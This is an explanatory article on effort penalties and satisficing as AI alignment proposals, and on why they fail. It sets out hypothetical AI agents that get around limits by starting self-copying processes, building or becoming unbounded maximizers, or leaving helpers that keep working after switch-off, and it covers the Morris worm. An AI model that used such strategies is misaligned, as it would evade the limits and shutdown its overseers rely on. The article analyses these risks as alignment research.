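# Effort penalties on AI agents and the cheap extreme strategies that defeat them

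## What is an effort penalty, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to bring something about. An effort penalty is a part of the agent's goal that subtracts points for the effort it uses, which designers may measure as computation, time, energy or money. The agent also gains points for the result, so designers hope it will do a modest job and stop when further work would lose more points than it gains. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. It is meant to address the worry that an agent with a small, harmless goal might pursue that goal without limit.

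### The broom and the cauldron

The usual illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom goes on pouring until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, used the scene in a 2016 Stanford talk, which appeared as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Suppose that Mickey writes down the broom's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number:

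- U = 1 if the cauldron is full
- U = 0 if the cauldron is not full

Each action the broom could take may lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. The broom compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Here that sum is 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full), which equals P(full), the probability that the cauldron ends up full. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is called a maximizer.

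Theorists like this model of an advanced agent because many departures from it are plainly wasteful. Yudkowsky gives the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will therefore keep paying for rides around the loop forever.

The broom's goal concerns only one cauldron, and more water earns nothing once it is full, but the broom keeps adding water because it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. A careful reasoner never gives a matter of fact a probability of exactly 1, a principle that statisticians call Cromwell's rule. The broom's camera could be faulty, or its memory of the last ten buckets corrupt, so P(full) stays a little below 1 even when the cauldron looks full, and another bucket raises it a little. For every plan there is a slightly better one that takes slightly more work, and the maximizer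 always prefers it, up to the most effort it can exert. Yudkowsky also considered a version with a deadline of 1 p.m., in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them his), but a deadline doesn't remove the uncertainty.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made the same point in a 2017 talk at Google, which became MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare will look for ways to use them, since the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares traced the problem to the word "expected", because the goal has an upper limit but the probability of reaching it can always increase.

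The argument assumes that effort carries little or no penalty and that there is always something left to do that helps on balance. Another bucket might do more harm than good, since a careless pour could crack the cauldron, but the broom has other options. It could check its camera, stand guard, or make more brooms, as happens in the film, and it needs only one option that raises the probability that the cauldron is full. An effort penalty is meant to make the first assumption false.

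An older alternative to maximizing, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is satisficing, or accepting any option that meets a set threshold. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room for no more than $150 and is indifferent between rooms at $149, $100 and $1. A satisficing broom might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It can find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and stop, because it doesn't count a plan that takes more effort as better.

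The weakness is that no harder plan counts as worse either. Flooding the workshop also passes 0.95, and so the threshold permits restraint without requiring it. (It may even permit the satisficer to build a maximizer and leave the job to that.)

### Tasks and mild optimization

Mickey wanted what Yudkowsky calls a task, which is a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible while working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits. "Fill this cauldron by 1 p.m." doesn't limit the effort of a maximizer, although it seems to. The satisficing version, "carry out a plan that fills it with at least 95% probability", is a task, as far as Yudkowsky could tell. He added that the whole agent is limited only if its parts are. A broom with a sensible top-level goal could still contain a subprocess that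 tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, with no natural stopping point.

The other term, mild optimization, describes how hard the agent tries. In an example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a mildly optimizing agent asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, without pursuing tiny further improvements to its score. A satisficing agent only needs a solution that meets a threshold. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of a pink car, it can accept a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme the measures involved.

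Low impact is a separate property from mild optimization. A low-impact agent tries to change little in the world apart from what it was told to do, but it may try *very hard* to change little, searching through strange plans for one with slightly fewer side effects. If the measure of impact contains a subtle flaw, that search is likely to find it. A mild optimizer searches less hard, so it is less likely to find the flaw, but it doesn't guarantee few side effects, because a plan that takes little effort can still do a lot of damage. Yudkowsky wanted both properties together, so that each would compensate for defects in the other.

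The 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, lists mild optimization as the seventh of eight open areas of alignment research. It describes a system that makes as many paperclips as physics allows. A second system, told to make exactly 1,000, spends everything it has on making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors work. A third, under an impact penalty, devotes all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it. The agenda calls instead for a system that would "not try so hard" and would achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, by plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible.

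Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they had little to build on. Many AI systems of the time were mild optimizers only because they were weak, and that mildness disappears as systems improve. Programmers made chess games beatable by limiting how many moves ahead the program searched, which works for chess but offers little guidance for limiting an agent that acts in the real world.

Regularization, the standard machine learning practice of adding a penalty that discourages extreme solutions, would have been the natural tool. But a penalty needs something to measure, and the agenda said that "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization." There were metrics for something like the capability to optimize, including one that scores an agent's performance across many environments, but to the researchers' knowledge nobody had tried to use one to limit optimization. They suggested looking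 for a penalty that would lead a system to finish quickly and waste little, rather than one that would simply make it act less intelligently.

### Putting a price on effort

An effort penalty gets around the measurement problem by charging for something that one can count. Hard optimization usually eats up computation, time or materials, so a designer can charge for those and hope that the optimization shrinks with them. The agent then maximizes

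U − λC

where U is the value of the result, C is the effort and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of effort. The agent is still a maximizer. What has changed is that the last sliver of probability now has to pay for itself.

Suppose the cauldron looks full, but the broom still assigns a 10% chance that it isn't, and each extra bucket halves that chance. The first extra bucket is then worth 0.05, the second 0.025, and so on. The broom keeps fetching buckets only while the next one is worth more than λ.

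| Price per bucket (λ) | Extra buckets fetched | Doubt left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end to them | shrinks towards 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | about 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |

Any effort penalty above zero prevents the flood, or at least one made with buckets. Because U never exceeds 1, the penalty also limits how much effort can be worthwhile.

The bottom row suggests the opposite failure. If filling an empty cauldron takes ten buckets and each carries a penalty of 0.1, the total penalty is 1, the entire value of success, and the broom does best by standing still. Engineers run into the same problem when they train today's AI agents with such penalties. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to make fewer tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a search engine), because at least one call was removable in 82.8% of the 221 runs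 they examined. But when they trained their largest model with a conventional efficiency reward for comparison, it drifted partway through training towards making no calls at all.

Proposals differ over what C should count. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, thinks mainly of computation, either all that an agent uses or only the part it uses to decide between actions. Computation is attractive because engineers already know how to penalize it. In one design by the computer scientist Alex Graves, a neural network controls how long it computes, and its training score drops as computing time increases. The hope is that an agent penalized for its own thinking will settle for a good-enough plan, since searching for a better one also lowers its score. Kinniment mentions energy and general resource use as broader measures that would count thinking along with everything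 else.

Effort can also be measured in elapsed time, in money, which combines several kinds of effort into one figure, or in number of actions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with limits on tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), calls to other software, and steps taken in the environment.

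The effect of an effort penalty depends on which resource it measures. For the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a penalty on computation would discourage planning at length but would hardly discourage carrying water all night without thinking. A penalty on energy would discourage both.

### Penalties, caps and effort settings

A penalty differs from a cap, which is a limit that someone else enforces. If Mickey's spell ran out after fifty buckets, the broom's goal would be unchanged, and it would have every reason to pour all fifty. Under a penalty, the broom itself would stop when another bucket was no longer worth fetching, whether that was after fifty buckets or after six. A cap has the advantage of working whatever the agent's goal is, which helps when nobody is sure what that goal is.

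Developers of commercial agents routinely rely on caps. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to building agents on its Claude models, describes one limit on rounds of tool use and another on dollars spent. Both are off unless the developer sets them. The dollar limit includes spending by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Once the limit is reached, the software starts no more subagents and stops any still running in the background. OpenAI offers a cap on the tokens in a single response and warns that a model that reaches it stops, possibly before producing any visible answer.

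The same companies also offer a setting called "effort", which is easy to confuse with an effort penalty. As of late 2026, Claude models accept up to five effort levels, from low to max. At lower levels a model thinks less, writes less and makes fewer tool calls. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and notes that even at a low level the model will still think about a sufficiently hard problem. OpenAI likewise says its own setting guides how much the model thinks.

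Anthropic also lets developers give a model a token allowance for a whole job, with a running countdown the model can see. This is closer to a budget, but *Task budgets* calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may overrun it when stopping midway would do more harm than finishing.

The person who sends the request decides how to trade results against effort, and none of these descriptions mentions a term in the model's goal that does so. Anthropic advises developers that the top effort level often gives only a small gain over the one below and costs more, and it leaves them to decide whether the gain is worth it.

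Such a setting may still result from a penalty applied during training. Ye and colleagues put a tag for low or high effort in the prompt and, during training, penalized each tool call more heavily under the low tag, so that one model learned to work at both levels. Lamb and colleagues report that the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained a separate expert model for each effort level, with a reward that drops in a step when the model exceeds its effort limit, and then merged the experts into one model.

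Such penalties are used during training, where they shape a model's habits, whereas the penalty in U − λC is part of how an agent chooses among plans. A trained model that uses few tokens may be weighing each plan's benefit against the effort it takes, or it may only have learned to be brief. The theoretical case for effort penalties assumes an agent that weighs benefit against effort well.

The objection to an effort penalty is that some plans may take the agent almost no effort and still have extreme effects. Examples include starting a process that never stops and building a second system that maximizes the goal without restraint.

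## Why does a limit on effort not limit effects?

An effort penalty does guarantee something. Suppose the agent can always choose the null action, which means doing nothing, and that doing nothing takes no effort. Suppose also that U never rises above some maximum, Umax, or falls below some minimum, Umin. The null action then scores at least Umin. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, so the plan it picks must do at least as well:

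(expected U of the chosen plan) − λC ≥ Umin

No plan has an expected U above Umax, so Umax − λC ≥ Umin, which rearranges to

C ≤ (Umax − Umin)/λ

If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and λ is 0.01, the agent never chooses a plan that takes more than 100 units of effort. This holds however intelligent the agent is, because no plan can be worth more than Umax, which is 1 here.

The most effort the agent will use is often lower, because effort is worthwhile only if it improves on doing nothing. If somebody else will fill the cauldron with probability 0.6, the agent can raise that probability by at most 0.4, so it will use at most 40 units of effort.

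The formula gives no ceiling for an agent whose U is the number of paperclips in existence, because that U has no Umax. When the agent can't tell in advance how much effort a plan will take, the ceiling applies to the expected effort. A plan that usually takes 10 units but has a 1% chance of taking 5,000 has an expected effort of about 60, so it could still fall under the ceiling.

### The missing premise

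People want to limit effort because they care about what happens to the world, but the world enters the derivation only through U. To infer limited effects from limited effort, we need another premise, that for some function f, a plan with effort C never has effects larger than f(C). If that were true, an agent limited to 100 units of effort could do at most f(100) damage, and a designer could raise λ until that amount was tolerable.

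A limit on effort limits effects only if each unit of effort can have only a limited effect. Carrying buckets satisfies this premise. If a bucket holds 10 litres, 100 buckets can't spill more than 1,000 litres, so a penalty on carrying buckets is also a penalty on flooding. Digging and driving work in roughly the same way, which may be why the premise is easy to miss. Mickey's own effort doesn't satisfy it, because he flooded the workshop by casting a single spell.

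Physics doesn't supply f, because the energy that moves a heavy object needn't come from the agent. James Clerk Maxwell's *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873) describes systems that store energy but can't start turning it into motion until they reach a certain configuration. The work needed to get them there may be vanishingly small, and in general it "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, a word that starts a war and a spore that blights potatoes. Maxwell was writing about determinism, but these examples cover the main ways in which the premise fails.

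A small effort, such as dislodging a rock or striking a spark, can have a large effect by releasing stored energy. Striking a match takes the same effort in a wet forest as in a dry one, but in the dry forest it can start a large fire, because the fire's energy comes from the wood.

An agent can cause large effects with little effort by giving an order that people or machines carry out. Typing an order for a billion paperclips takes hardly more effort than typing one for a thousand, because the factory does the work of making them.

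Suppose an agent starts a machine that takes a day to build a copy of itself, and every copy does the same. After 30 days there are about a billion machines, although the agent has done nothing since starting the first one. Growth stops when the materials run out or somebody intervenes, and neither depends on how much effort the agent spent.

An unbounded process keeps running or growing without further input from whoever started it, though it may still hit a physical limit. It needs no goal or intelligence. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gave the example of a paperclip-making von Neumann machine, which builds copies of itself and could be extremely dangerous without being "anywhere near a maximizer".

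A capable agent that is penalized for effort has a strong reason to look for opportunities to cause large effects with little effort, even if they are rare. Maxwell called these opportunities isolated points that make up no appreciable fraction of a life, and an agent acting at random would seldom hit one. But he also thought that all great human achievements depend on exploiting them when they occur.

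*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, so the danger comes from competence. The paper concludes that avoiding catastrophe with such a goal requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that limiting them by the right amount also produces valuable results. An effort penalty is a different kind of restraint, because it limits how much effort the agent uses but not what the agent can achieve with that effort.

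An agent is likely to achieve more with the same effort as it becomes more capable. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is true of smarter and better-equipped people. They imagine offering people who profess no vast ambitions a friendly genie that grants wishes faithfully and lists the side effects in advance. They suggest that these people would at least consider wiping out malaria, which would take a one-sentence wish. So even if some f held for today's agents, a more capable agent would have a larger one, and a value of λ that was once safe might stop being safe.

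### The Morris worm

Some software already starts tiny and spreads by copying itself. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and can spread a fully working copy of itself to other machines. Morris's worm got in through flaws in common utility programs or by guessing passwords. It planted a 99-line starter program, which fetched the rest of the worm from the machine that had sent it. The new copy then searched for more machines.

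According to Spafford's chronology, the worm had infected a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by about 6 p.m., and people at Stanford discovered it at 9 p.m. Shortly before midnight it reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah. Within an hour the load there, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, climbed to 100, when it would normally have been below 10. By early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers.

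Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, puts the whole network at over 60,000 computers. The press reported that 6,000 were infected. That figure reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines. Somebody applied that percentage to the whole internet, although the proportion of vulnerable computers differed at other sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

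According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decision that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to demonstrate weak security without drawing attention to the worm, so he meant it to use very little computing time. The worm would check whether a computer already had a copy and leave if the computer reported one. But Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by faking that report, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received one. He also designed the worm so that shutting down a computer would kill it. People typically shut down their machines every week or two, so this would have kept copies from piling up if he hadn't greatly underestimated how often the worm would try to reinfect a machine.

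Spafford, working from the code, described a slightly different rule, in which one copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. He thought this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in one night. If all had succeeded, a one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 permanent copies on that computer.

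Morris did limit effort in a sense, because each copy was supposed to use little of the computer it ran on. But the total load depended on the number of copies, which he had misjudged. The size of his mistake had nothing to do with how hard he had worked. He began writing the program in October, so it took him about a month at most, and a rule of one in 7,000 would have been no more work to write than one in seven.

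Once Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Experts, mostly from universities, took about two days to clear the worm from most sites. It destroyed no files, and the main harm was lost time, which the court valued at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation.

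The worm was far from a catastrophe, because it could run on only two families of computers and people who understood it were soon working against it. Those limits came from the network and its defenders. GAO also reported that, according to computer experts, a slightly enhanced version could have erased files or altered them undetected for weeks.

### Three plans for 1,000 paperclips

An example with made-up numbers shows how an effort penalty deals with such a process. An agent has to make 1,000 paperclips. U is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent has three plans:

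- **Ordinary plan:** buy some wire, bend it into paperclips and count them. This takes 20 units of effort and succeeds with probability 0.97.
- **Brute-force plan:** seize all the steel and machinery within reach, make an enormous number of spares, and check the count again and again. This takes 200 units and succeeds with probability 0.9999.
- **Self-copier:** start a machine that turns any metal it finds into paperclips and more machines, with no rule for stopping. This takes 3 units.

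The self-copier might break down before it has made 1,000 paperclips, and its score depends on how likely that is. The table gives each plan's score, U − λC, for two success rates of the self-copier.

| Price of effort (λ) | Ordinary | Brute force | Self-copier, 0.99 | Self-copier, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.987 | 0.897 |
| 0.01 | 0.770 | −1.000 | 0.960 | 0.870 |
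| 0.1 | −1.030 | −19.000 | 0.690 | 0.600 |
| 0.4 | −7.030 | −79.000 | −0.210 | −0.300 |

If the only plans available are the ordinary one and brute force, the penalty works as designed, and even a tiny penalty on effort prevents the very destructive brute-force plan. Brute force raises the chance of success by 0.0299 but takes 180 more units of effort, so the agent prefers it only if the penalty per unit, λ, is below 0.0299/180, or about 0.00017. Above that, the agent prefers the ordinary plan until λ reaches about 0.0485, where making paperclips stops being worthwhile.

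The agent can also start the self-copier, which has a success rate of 0.99. This takes less effort than the ordinary plan and is more likely to work, so it scores higher at every λ, and the agent never chooses the ordinary plan. The self-copier's lead over that plan is 0.02 + 17λ, so it grows as the effort penalty rises. Brute force still scores highest when λ is below about 0.00005. From there until λ reaches 0.33 the agent starts the self-copier, and above 0.33 it does nothing.

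An effort penalty can make an agent choose a self-copier it would otherwise reject. An agent with no penalty would already prefer this self-copier to the ordinary plan, but suppose its success rate were 0.90 and brute force weren't available. Without a penalty, the agent would then make paperclips in the ordinary way, which has a 0.97 chance of success. The self-copier takes 17 fewer units of effort and is 0.07 less likely to succeed, so the agent switches to it once λ exceeds 0.07/17, or about 0.0041.

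The agent's score in this example doesn't depend on what the self-copier does after the thousandth paperclip, because U has already reached 1 and the machines' later work doesn't count as the agent's effort. Nothing in the agent's objective tells it to avoid the ordinary plan or to make more than 1,000 paperclips.

A plan is worth choosing over doing nothing only if the penalty weight λ is below the plan's chance of success divided by its effort. That ratio is 0.005 for brute force, 0.0485 for the ordinary plan and at least 0.30 for the self-copier. The penalty therefore favors plans that are likely to achieve the goal for little effort, regardless of their other effects. Plans with a very high ratio often rely on something else to do the work, such as a fire or a self-copying machine, which may keep going after the goal is met.

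Low-effort plans are not always extreme. If the agent could order a box of 1,000 paperclips from a shop for 1 unit of effort, with a 0.99 chance of delivery, that would beat both versions of the self-copier at every penalty rate low enough for anything to be worth doing. For errands like this one, the working plan that takes the least effort is usually harmless, because other people have already made the harmless way easy. The worry applies more to tasks that nobody has made easy, such as curing cancer, the example Yudkowsky and Soares use. An effort penalty measures only effort, so it can't distinguish a low-effort plan that relies on a shop from one that relies on a self-copying machine.

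### Raising the price of effort

One could reply that λ was too low. The ceiling on effort is (Umax − Umin)/λ, so a designer can make it as small as they like by raising λ, and a small enough ceiling should rule out the self-copier along with everything else.

A high enough effort penalty λ does rule out the extreme plan, but it rules out plans that take more effort first. At λ = 0.1 the ceiling is 10 units of effort, and the ordinary plan is already ruled out. The self-copying plan remains worthwhile until λ reaches 0.30 or 0.33, depending on its chance of success, and by then the agent will do nothing that takes more than about 3 units. If another extreme plan takes only half a unit, such as sending a single message, λ has to go higher still. Eventually the agent does nothing at all, which is safe but useless. Making success worth less doesn't help either, because halving the value of U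 affects the agent's choices in the same way as doubling λ.

When the self-copier's success rate is 0.90, an effort penalty between about 0.00017 and 0.0041 is high enough to rule out brute force but too low to make the self-copier attractive, so the agent makes its paperclips in the ordinary way. This range shrinks as the self-copier becomes more reliable, and disappears once its success rate passes about 0.967. A designer would need to know how well the self-copier works, and would have to recalculate the range whenever the agent found a way to improve the self-copier.

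Trial and error might get around this. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested a different penalty, on changes to an agent's ability to pursue other goals. In one of its small grid worlds, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Side effects of this kind began to appear when λ, the weight on the penalty, was small, and the agent never finished by reaching the goal when λ was above 1. According to the paper, a designer can seemingly start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

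Lowering λ gradually makes sense if the penalty measures the harm the designer fears, because the first useful plans to appear should then be the least harmful. With a penalty on effort, the first to appear are those that achieve the most per unit of effort. In the paperclip example, the designer starts at λ = 1, where the agent does nothing, and lowers it in small steps. When λ reaches 0.33 or 0.30, the agent's first effective action is to start the self-copier.

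The designer could run the search in a simulation, or read each plan before allowing the agent to carry it out. Either might work, if the simulation is realistic enough or the reader can recognize a dangerous plan. But then the checking, not the effort penalty, stops the self-copier. A designer who could reliably spot every such plan could forbid them all, regardless of the effort penalty.

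## Why can building a maximizer count as a small effort?

An agent can also leave its task to a system that, unlike the self-copying machine, has a goal. This could be a subagent that maximizes the agent's goal and puts no limit on its own effort. The agent itself may do very little, because it only has to build or start the subagent. If the agent can edit its own program, it may not need a subagent, since it could turn itself into a maximizer.

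Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that building a maximizer can be an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target. Satisficers have no effort penalty. Adding one makes the problem worse in one respect, because it gives the agent a reason to prefer the easy option, which a satisficer's design merely permits.

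### From satisficer to maximizer

Armstrong's satisficer has a utility function U and a target level of expected utility. If U is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, the agent is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. He compared a world that contains a maximizer of U with one that contains a satisficer:

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

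E stands for the expected value, and the two agents are otherwise alike. The satisficer sometimes passes over the option with the highest expected U, so on average it can't achieve more U than the maximizer. Armstrong allowed one exception, when other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer. The exception is narrow because a competent maximizer already accounts for any opposition its *actions* would provoke.

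Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy for reaching its target. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer do the work. If the rewriting is simple, rewriting itself takes less effort. Armstrong concluded that unless programmers ban every variant of this trick, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

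The inequality alone supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. If the agent would reach its target by staying a satisficer, it would also reach it by becoming a maximizer, so both plans pass, but this gives no reason to pick the second. According to Arbital's *Other-izing*, an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least θ will approve becoming a maximizer whenever it expects the maximizing version of itself to achieve at least θ. Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent", because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not "reflectively stable", because it can also approve of building other kinds of agent.

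### Sally and the game show

A commenter called BruceyB came up with a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally calculates her expected total as a satisficer and as a maximizer. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 paperclips because they meet her target, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, so her expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets the target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

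The example depends on the choice of target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is, and with a target above 9, becoming a maximizer wouldn't help. She also doesn't need to become a maximizer, because if she raised her own target to 10, she would refuse the first prize and get the same expected total of 9.

She has this problem because she judges one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance ("if I win, I refuse the first prize"), she would pass without any rewriting. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would behave like a maximizer anyway in many situations, and that one with limited foresight might become a maximizer as a precaution. Another commenter pointed out that a strategy-choosing satisficer still differs from a maximizer, because when several strategies meet the target, it can choose between them by whatever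 rule it originally had.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

Satisficing doesn't supply a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. A maximizer rarely faces exact ties, but a satisficer may have thousands of acceptable plans. By 2015 Armstrong had come to regard this undefined behavior as the real problem with satisficers. An agent that can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip might press the button and do nothing else. It might also turn itself into a maximizer, which would press the button too, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese before pressing the button. All of these plans meet the target.

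The agent's choice then depends on how it searches. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and since that may well meet the 99.9% threshold, the system would stop searching and do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, acknowledges this flaw. Satisficing would work if the search always reached easy, ordinary strategies first, but a search that starts with simple plans could reach "make as many as possible" early because that plan is very simple to state.

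A satisficer can also accept a worse result than it could easily get. Arbital describes one that needs an expected utility of 0.95 and has a plan with an expected utility of 0.98. It could just as well follow that plan 97% of the time and otherwise do something with zero utility, because 0.97 × 0.98 is still slightly above 0.95.

An effort penalty may fail to prevent extreme plans if another system will make the paperclips. The penalty favors the acceptable plan that takes the agent the least work, and building an unlimited paperclip maker may take the agent less work than building a careful one.

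### Helpers that carry on

Rewriting oneself is a fairly unusual form of the problem. Tim Tyler replied to Armstrong that satisficers are less inclined to become maximizers than to build them, because building a "minion" to gather resources for them is simple and effective. The minion may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs.

Tyler had come to this through a different question, how to build a superintelligent machine that doesn't object when people switch it off. In his 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, he pointed out that it is hard to define what has to be off. A machine may build other machines or subcontract its work, so an owner who turns it off may still face "an army of its minions and hired help" working on the original task. The machine has reason to recruit them because they add to its powers and make it less vulnerable to an attack on its center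 of operations.

Tyler also saw a dilemma about how far ahead such a machine should look. If its goals extend past its switch-off date, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage what happens then. If they don't, it will put off problems until after that date. For example, a machine with no goals beyond 2100 would leave its waste to be dealt with after 2100. This second kind of machine resembles the paperclip agent, whose goal didn't cover what its self-copier did after the thousandth paperclip.

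He was still fairly optimistic. He proposed putting the machine into a quiet state before switching it off. In that state it would score points only for *not* doing the things that used to earn them, which would give it a motive to call off its helpers. He also wanted people to stop the machine regularly for inspection, though he expected that its usefulness would be the main obstacle to doing so.

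Arbital extends the danger to things much simpler than a full subagent. Even a thermostat forces one part of the world towards a particular temperature, and an agent's own thinking has many steps at which taking the top-ranked solution is no harder than taking a random good one. A designer who wants an agent to stay mild has to worry about all of these cases.

The same article compares the agent to a person, suggesting that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence at some point gets lazy and builds an AI to do things for it, because that takes only limited effort. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the comparison in *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online supplement to their book. They distinguish an AI that hates work from one that does whatever gets the job done and then stops. Once it was smart enough, the AI that stops when the job is done would find building a harder-working mind about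 as easy as doing the job. The AI that hates work would welcome an easy way to build such a mind, and a penalty on effort is an attempt to create this kind of AI.

### Putting the limit inside the goal

Armstrong's satisficer keeps its target separate from its utility function. It still counts ten paperclips as better than nine, and simply doesn't insist on the tenth. One critic in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought that this made the conclusion automatic. Give an agent a maximizer's utility function, add a target that the function doesn't mention, and of course the agent will treat the target as an outside imposition. The critic proposed putting the limit inside the function, in one of two ways:

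- The score equals the expected number of paperclips up to 9, and stays at 9 from there on.
- The score is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise.

An agent with the first score is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a paperclip maximizer, if it can reach 9 either way. An agent with the second strictly prefers to stay modest, because a paperclip maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong replied that both agents are just maximizers with a bounded utility function, and he and the critic agreed that their remaining disagreement was mostly about wording.

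The first agent is indifferent between making nine paperclips and building a paperclip maximizer, so even a small effort penalty decides which it does. It will build the maximizer whenever that takes less effort. The second agent won't, however little effort it takes. But it could still build a system that maximizes the second agent's score, and that system might go to great lengths to keep the expected number of paperclips within the range.

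Capping an agent's goal can also make an unlimited maximizer a bad replacement for the agent. Another commenter imagined a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent that counts only the first nine paperclips it gets would reject the gamble and make nine. It would be foolish to turn itself into an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which might gamble everything away. It could safely turn into a maximizer of its own capped goal, but that maximizer would have the same problem as the broom with the cauldron.

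Armstrong later designed an agent that doesn't turn into a maximizer of U, at least not directly. This "doubly bounded satisficer", from *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), acts so that the expected value of U falls between two bounds, q and r. Becoming a maximizer might push the expected value above r, and becoming a minimizer might push it below q.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on where the bounds are. Suppose it will see two random numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and must choose one as its U. Always taking the larger gives an average of 2/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2. The agent has to act almost exactly like a maximizer if the bounds are just either side of 2/3, but can toss a coin if they are just either side of 1/2. An intermediate rule is to take the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and choose at random otherwise. This rule averages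 25/48. Armstrong's post gives 19/48, which must be a slip, since the rule can't do worse than choosing at random. As he says, no natural utility function has this rule as its maximizing policy.

Armstrong said that the design isn't directly useful for anything. When there is no uncertainty, the agent can still turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, which equals 1 when U lies between q and r and 0 otherwise. The bounds also don't restrict how the agent gets U into that range. If a designer added an effort penalty, the agent would look for the easiest way to do it, and could use a powerful helper that happened to put U in that range.

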